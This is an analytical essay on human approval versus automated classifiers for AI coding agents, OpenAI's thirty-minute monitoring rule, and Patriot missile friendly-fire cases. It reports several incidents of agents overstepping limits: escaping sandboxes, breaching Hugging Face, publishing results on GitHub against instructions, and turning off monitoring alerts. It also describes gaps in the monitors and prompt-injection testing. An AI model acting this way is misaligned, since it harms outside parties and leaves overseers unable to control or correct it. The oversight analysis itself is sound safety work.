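People get worse at reviewing requests when they do it all day, and the person who takes over in these cases sees far fewer requests than someone who has to approve every action. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in the March figures and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people click without reading.

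The approval rate by itself is weak evidence that users review prompts carelessly. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is more than real users approve. People also reject harmless actions because they want the work done differently.

Many users had taken steps to avoid permission prompts, so their realistic alternative to auto mode was no review at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in languages such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

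OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". Some users also approved commands they didn't understand.

The problem is widespread because many products depend on human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual actions. A single request to reorganise part of a program could trigger dozens of prompts. The paper compares this with web browsers, where people have clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings without reading them.

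Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections are matters of taste, but they still show that people read the plans.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured human approval directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

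The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
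| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the person both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gotten through.

Adding a person helps so little partly because testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which were apparently harder for both. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

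Those six catches would also take a lot of time in ordinary work. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the classifier allows. At ten seconds each, that is almost 500 hours. Someone who knows that a machine checks every command might also look less carefully, as weapons crews have done.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when in the session the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster from the start.

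The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands while they were still fresh, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for their poor results. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or they may not have understood the commands. Shortening sessions or spacing out the prompts would not, on its own, solve most of the problem.

### How far the study applies to real work

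Anthropic sells the product that performed better in the comparison, and it ran the study through a company it hired. The artificial setting raises more serious doubts. The testers had no code, customers or employer to protect in the test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with access to a live database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is unclear which effect was larger, but either would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 points.

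The type of command matters more. A reader can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, and a language model reads text well. A user's main advantage over the classifier is knowing what she wants and which files, jobs and servers belong to her. The testers had little of this knowledge because they were working on someone else's project.

The study also measures only the miss rate, not the false-positive rate, because every planted command was dangerous. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the session's ordinary prompts the testers rejected or the classifier would have blocked. It has changed the classifier since March but hasn't published a new false-positive rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate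 on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but without a matching figure for harmless actions, it is impossible to know whether the changes also caused more false blocks.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that a classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

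Anthropic supports the study with data from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that a model graded as severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode has the higher overall rate of severe harm. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Severe harm would then have occurred in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. People also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be working on riskier systems.

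Anthropic's recommendations are more cautious than the headline comparison. In March, the company conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests with a clear aim but unclear limits. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In a typical request, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" in a system that also held other people's similarly named jobs. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

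The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

| Actions counted | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits, never checked | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

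Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the unchecked file edits. In this test the project folder also contained files that recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing them could do the same damage as running a command. Those edits should count as errors when measuring how safe auto mode is for a user, but not when assessing the classifier's judgement.

The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did check, and here the difficulty of the cases explains much of the gap. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Whether an action was safe often depended on who owned a job, which the classifier couldn't look up because Anthropic hides tool output from it. Anthropic had found on its own data that the classifier recognised danger well but judged consent poorly, and these requests mainly tested its judgment of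 consent.

The false-positive rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 0.4% rate comes from ordinary work, most of which looks nothing like an attack. The safe actions in the stress test resembled unsafe ones, and many involved live systems. When the request concerned a live or shared system instead of a test system, the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the share of unsafe actions missed fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

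On these tasks, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a blocked action was no more likely to be unsafe than an allowed one. Thirteen of the 22 false blocks came from service restarts, where the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted again. The true false-positive rate may therefore be lower, but the classifier would still have missed most of the unsafe actions. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% for the same agent without any permission checks, a gain of about four tasks in 128.

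Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, and they warn against applying them to ordinary use. More than half of the actions in their test were unsafe, they ran each request only once, and a Claude model judged the outcomes, agreeing with a human checker in 44 of 50 cases. They tested the classifier as it was in April, and Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Nobody has published a repeat of the test.

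Nobody has put these 128 requests to human reviewers either, though that comparison would matter most. A developer asked to approve the cancellation of a particular job may know at once that it isn't hers. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because some decisions depend on information that the user never typed and no model can infer. Their argument is strong for ambiguous requests, where an attentive owner may well add more than the testers' extra 0.6 points. But it assumes that the user reads the prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers either didn't read it or didn't understand it.

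### Commands with hidden effects

A reviewer who sees only the command cannot detect some harms. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another. A person reading the permission prompt would be no better able than the classifier to tell which files it would delete.

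Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks with hidden damage of this kind and on 102 "safe twins", which had the same request and command but a harmless tool behind them. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. On a second benchmark, in which more of the danger was visible, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm. The harm figures are shares of tasks, not miss rates, since an agent can also avoid the harmful step by itself. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the figures are better evidence about the design than about the version Anthropic's customers use.

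Wu and colleagues' own stricter reviewer model, working from the conversation alone, reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When they first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the reviewer what had changed, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. If the reviewer refused, the system discarded the copy. Both error rates could fall together because the reviewer judged the command's observed effects instead of predicting them. The method works only for effects that stay inside the copy; it can't undo a sent message, for example. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method on a benchmark that they partly built, and they didn't include attackers who adapt to the method.

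### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it must ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate reviewer agent answers these requests in place of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

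Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

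OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if the users were right to approve every request. People approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The rate also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, because OpenAI counts only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review refused about 0.07% of all actions.

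On synthetic examples, OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of three kinds of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads). Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, which may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee.

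Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% without checks and more than two thirds lower with Auto-review. The comparison is therefore a better test of Auto-review than of auto mode. The results don't cover a new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published them.

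Neither system protects users who turn it off. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a few reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without running the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

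## OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for pausing model activity

When auto mode wrongly blocks a coding agent, the agent usually just has to retry once, but an alarm that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 can stop a whole training run. A false alarm leaves expensive hardware idle, but if the alarm fails to go off when it should, agents can be free to attack other companies' systems. Such an attack had happened the month before, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets.

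OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new monitoring. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the model activity.

### From a suspicious token to a pause

In OpenAI's monitoring cascade, classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it generates, much as Anthropic's probe does, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use far more compute. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any reasoning available to them and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern.

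If the system finds a likely violation of a "critical security boundary", it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have half an hour to clear the alert.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitors all tool-based evaluations and all tool-based reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success). For Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, it monitors every use with tools. Before the July incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training and test runs that involved tools.

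OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. Anthropic's weapons classifiers add only about 1%, but they don't have to investigate long chains of actions. If inference takes 70% of the compute in a training run, OpenAI's monitoring adds 14% to the whole run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors.

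### Doubt leads to a stop

The default is to pause model activity unless staff "conclusively determine" within thirty minutes that the alert is a false positive. An alert that remains unclear therefore has the same effect as a real one.

This default still depends on a person, because OpenAI says only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". The announcement describes no mechanism that would stop the run if nobody receives the alert. The Next Web made the rule sound stricter, reporting that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. An automatic stop would be a much better safeguard at four in the morning, when staff might miss the alert.

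OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of top alerts or the share that are false, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 20 top alerts a week, one of them real, and staff clear 70% of the false ones within half an hour. They would clear about 13 of the 19 false alarms and needlessly pause the activity behind the other six. They would also pause the activity behind the real alert.

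| False alerts cleared in time | Needless pauses a week | Share of pauses that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 5% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 10% |
| 70% | 5.7 | 15% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 84% |

At a clearing rate of 70%, an alert that staff can't clear has a 15% chance of being real, so most pauses are still mistakes. Pausing is still the better choice if letting a real incident continue is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a needless pause. A breach of another company's systems would easily exceed that ratio. The result would be different if each pause lost days of work on a very large run.

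The table assumes that staff never clear a real alert by mistake. They may be tempted to, because 19 of every 20 alerts in this example are false and one of the three teams paged is the research team, which presumably wants its work to continue. If staff wrongly cleared one real alert in ten, five real incidents a year would continue with human approval. Requiring a conclusive finding should make such mistakes less likely, but staff would also clear a smaller share of alerts, and managers who want fewer interruptions will find it easier to relax the standard of proof than to improve the detectors.

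A longer deadline would also reduce needless pauses. If a full hour let staff clear 90% of false alerts instead of 70%, there would be about four fewer needless pauses a week, but the real incident would run for another half hour. OpenAI could instead pause at once and use the half hour to decide whether to resume. If staff took 20 minutes on each alert they cleared, pausing first would add about seven hours of stopped work a week across all 19 false alerts and end the one real incident half an hour sooner. Whether pausing first is better depends mostly on how much an agent can do in half an hour.

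### How much agents can do in an hour

If the alert and the review each take the full 30 minutes allowed, an activity can run for an hour after the monitors flag it. These deadlines don't cover the time before the flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which describes the system as of late October, a reviewer model checks the most advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. With checks 30 minutes apart, harmful activity that began just after one could continue for 90 minutes without anyone missing a deadline.

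OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the July Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had taken the full 30 minutes allowed, they would have paused the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

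The replay is favourable evidence, but OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what the agents had done, so the result is a poor guide to how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar behaviour. A replay also tests only whether the monitors raise an alert, not whether people would have believed it.

In the actual incident, detection took days, far longer than the thirty-minute deadline. The newsletter post *What happened* says that the attack was under way on 11 July and that the public learned on 16 July that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its own agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event. The announcement that the agents were OpenAI's came on 21 July.

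OpenAI traces the incident to training runs that began in May and June, when agents started using an improvised message board. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents left each other notes on the board for months without staff knowing about it. A cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

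So better detectors alone would not have been enough. The June alert had no deadline and no consequence if people left it open. The thirty-minute rule adds both, but only if the monitors give the alert the highest priority.

Other agents have needed much less than 30 hours. In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed conflicting instructions from the benchmark, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts. A pause at the one-hour mark might or might not have prevented publication, and a pause after publication would not have undone the disclosure.

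The rule therefore suits campaigns that take many hours, because each stage gives the monitors another chance to catch the activity. To prevent a single fast, irreversible act, OpenAI has to rely on barriers that work without human intervention. Nuclear plants divide work between operators and automatic systems for similar reasons.

### The monitor that pauses a session first

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the GitHub example and a different way of handling false alarms. The model involved could work on a problem for very long periods and often kept trying when restrictions would have made earlier models stop. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a new monitor.

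This monitor evaluates the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. If it detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

Pausing first is acceptable here because a false alarm stops one person's session, which that person can restart, whereas a training run may involve many agents and a lot of hardware. The user also knows what she asked for, while the paged teams have to reconstruct it. But she wants her task finished and may click through the alert, as most of Anthropic's testers did with their prompts. She may look more carefully at an occasional pause than at the fiftieth permission prompt, but OpenAI doesn't report how often users resumed or how often they were right to.

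OpenAI calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often without weakening it. OpenAI does not report how often the monitor interrupted before or after the change. To assess misses, it replayed a small set of past cases, in which the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones.

One of those low-severity misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI doesn't explain why it rated the miss low-severity. If the reason was that no harm resulted, the monitor's miss rate looks better than it should, because a similar command might work next time.

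OpenAI also offers customers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity" and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A flag from the monitor doesn't establish that the user broke a rule, which is fairer than counting an uncertain alarm as a strike against an account.

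### The pauses of August and September

The two pauses that made the news in 2026 lasted far longer than an hour, and management ordered them. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that on 7 August it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, after concluding that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

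The pause gave time for repairs and did not judge a particular event, so it has no false-positive rate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it but argued that a laboratory should pause for as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot on the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that.

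Business Today presents these times as a success because the team could investigate while the run was still under way. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If the alert had the highest priority and staff had not cleared it, the rule called for a pause about 45 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, so the stop came at least an hour and three quarters late.

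Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune, reports that a mechanism meant to stop the training automatically did not work and that engineers had to stop it by hand, which may explain part of the delay. If the report is correct, OpenAI had by then added an automatic stop, which its August announcement did not include. OpenAI revised both its procedures for intervening and its network controls.

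OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means, and its monitors had rated some of them less severe than expected. The monitors sometimes classified an agent as contained because it had not obtained the information it sought, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. The thirty-minute deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, so it does not cover a serious incident that is graded too low. If the detectors flagged 90% of serious incidents and graded 80% of those correctly, the deadline would apply to only 72% of serious incidents.

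The time from an agent's action to OpenAI's discovery of it has nevertheless fallen a great deal.

| Event | Time until OpenAI or its monitors noticed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to an Australian health portal, 18 June | 54 days | Mediafax |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | about a week | Fortune |
| Replay of the July incident with new monitors | about 30 minutes after the sandbox escape | Business Today |
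| Access to an outside chatbot, 20 September | about 15 minutes | Mediafax |

The improvement is large, although these are only the incidents OpenAI knows about, and it was still finding old ones in the autumn. By September, stopping the run took longer than noticing the problem.

After the incident, OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The rule of 18 August specifies when to pause but not what evidence is enough to resume, and in this case OpenAI judged its own repairs.

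Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

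### Alarms without a published error rate

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring as a series of layers, from activation probes to a human response. Neither the August announcement nor Business Today and The Tribune's reports on this follow-up give the number of top alerts, the false-alarm rate or the share of alerts that staff cleared within 30 minutes. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often the rule causes needless pauses.

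OpenAI should be able to estimate how many incidents its probes miss, because a random 5% of the activity that passes them goes on to further review anyway, according to NDTV Profit. If reviewers found two serious incidents in that sample, the best estimate of the total the probes had missed would be about 40. The sample is too small to catch missed incidents reliably. If the probes missed ten, there would be only a 40% chance that the sample included any of them.

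The most advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex now bypass the probes and go straight to the reviewer model, a change NDTV Profit attributes to the probes' sensitivity. The probes therefore can't cause a miss in those cases, but the 5% sample doesn't measure the reviewer model's own mistakes. To measure those mistakes, OpenAI has to rely on tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system).

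Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a monitoring system, and that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The thirty-minute clock starts with an alert, so the rule gives no protection if no alert arrives.

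OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the ways the company measures whether its models behave as intended, so the flags now have a second use. False alarms can therefore make a model look worse than it is, while learning to avoid the monitors can make it look better than it is. Alerts could become less frequent because the models had improved, because engineers had tuned the detectors to interrupt less often, or because the agents had become harder to catch.

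## Air defence and the decision to fire

OpenAI gives its staff half an hour to clear an alert, and if they pause a training run by mistake, they can restart it. Air-defence crews may have less than a minute, and they can't bring back an aircraft they have shot down. Official inquiries into their worst mistakes found that crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system trusted their computer when it was wrong in Iraq in 2003, while sailors on the cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data on their screens in the Persian Gulf in 1988.

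### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units had orders to intercept ballistic missiles but no orders to fire on aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

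Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a Patriot battery saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to the object's identification system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

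The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The RAF's board of inquiry partly blamed those rules and the criteria in the computer (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria work like an AI company's safety margin, and here a friendly jet coming in to land matched them.

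The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army trained its crews to fire early, to trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. According to FlightGlobal, these operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which was a reason to trust the computer to identify ballistic missiles but not anti-radiation missiles.

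### A silent transponder and missing codes

Military aircraft identify themselves through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The coalition used several kinds of code, including the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't respond. Ground crew had tested its transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The RAF had procedures for aircraft with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault.

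The battery couldn't use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the transponder had lost power, it presumably couldn't have answered in either mode, so the codes might have made no difference. Information from outside the battery would probably have helped more. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

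The missing reply was weak evidence of a threat. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. If IFF had failed on 1% of the Coalition flights, aircraft would have failed to reply on about 410 of them, or about 46 for every Iraqi missile.

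After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Such a warning would serve the same purpose as telling users when a classifier has flagged them.

### An order with two meanings

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years when he described the next shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

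After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot without losing the speed of automatic mode. They told units to leave the computers in automatic and put the launchers on standby, so the computer could fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

Some time later, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready as a precaution. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. The first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

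The commanders had added a human approval step, but the officer gave approval unintentionally. The commanders' procedure made the readiness switch also act as the trigger, so one order could mean either "get ready" or "shoot". An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair, arguing that the board judged the evidence with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

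The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in combat, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Patriot fired no more missiles and no longer put friendly aircraft at risk. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

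### Two in 41,000 or two in eleven

The Patriot system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles, but also two friendly aircraft. Its error rate depends on whether one divides those two mistakes by the number of friendly flights or by the number of engagements.

| Divided by | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 friendly flights | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| 11 engagements | 18%, or 2 in 11 | 2% to 52% |

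The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,700. The risk per flight, which matters to pilots, was small, but an officer about to fire needs to know how often the target turns out to be friendly, and that rate was disturbingly high. An error rate calculated per sighting of a friendly aircraft would be even lower than the per-flight rate. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have made millions of such sightings, which would put the rate at about one in a million or less.

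By the measures used for AI classifiers, this is a very good result. The false-positive rate per flight was a tenth of the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its weapons classifiers, although flights and chatbot queries are hardly comparable. Precision was as high as 82% largely because real attacks weren't very rare, at about one missile for every 4,600 friendly flights. With the same error rates, precision would have been about 17% at one missile per 100,000 flights, and any engagement in a month without attacks would have been a mistake.

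The total also combines two kinds of alarm. Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but the crew fired on the Tornado believing it was an anti-radiation missile. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was wrong. That error is consistent with the RAF board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, though one case can't establish an error rate.

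### Training crews to trust the system

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had mustered enough support to fix a problem seen so often in exercises. Another was that Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships couldn't reliably share information, which left a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. The last was that the Army had set up Patriot to run largely automatically, as a heavy missile attack would require, and then used it in skies full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

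Hawley traces this mismatch to the 1970s. Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when almost anything on the radar would be an enemy warhead. Early studies found that the automatic mode couldn't handle ambiguous aircraft tracks, and the Army at first told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to work automatically against Iraqi Scud missiles because people were too slow, and the Army came home convinced that it could trust the system. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was serious enough to change that view.

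Hawley warned the Army in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. Over the following years, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. It tested them on fixed drills, which don't prepare anyone for a computer error. After the shootdowns, a general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that for the most part they can't. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and if they don't understand it well enough to overrule it, the machine is in practice fully automatic.

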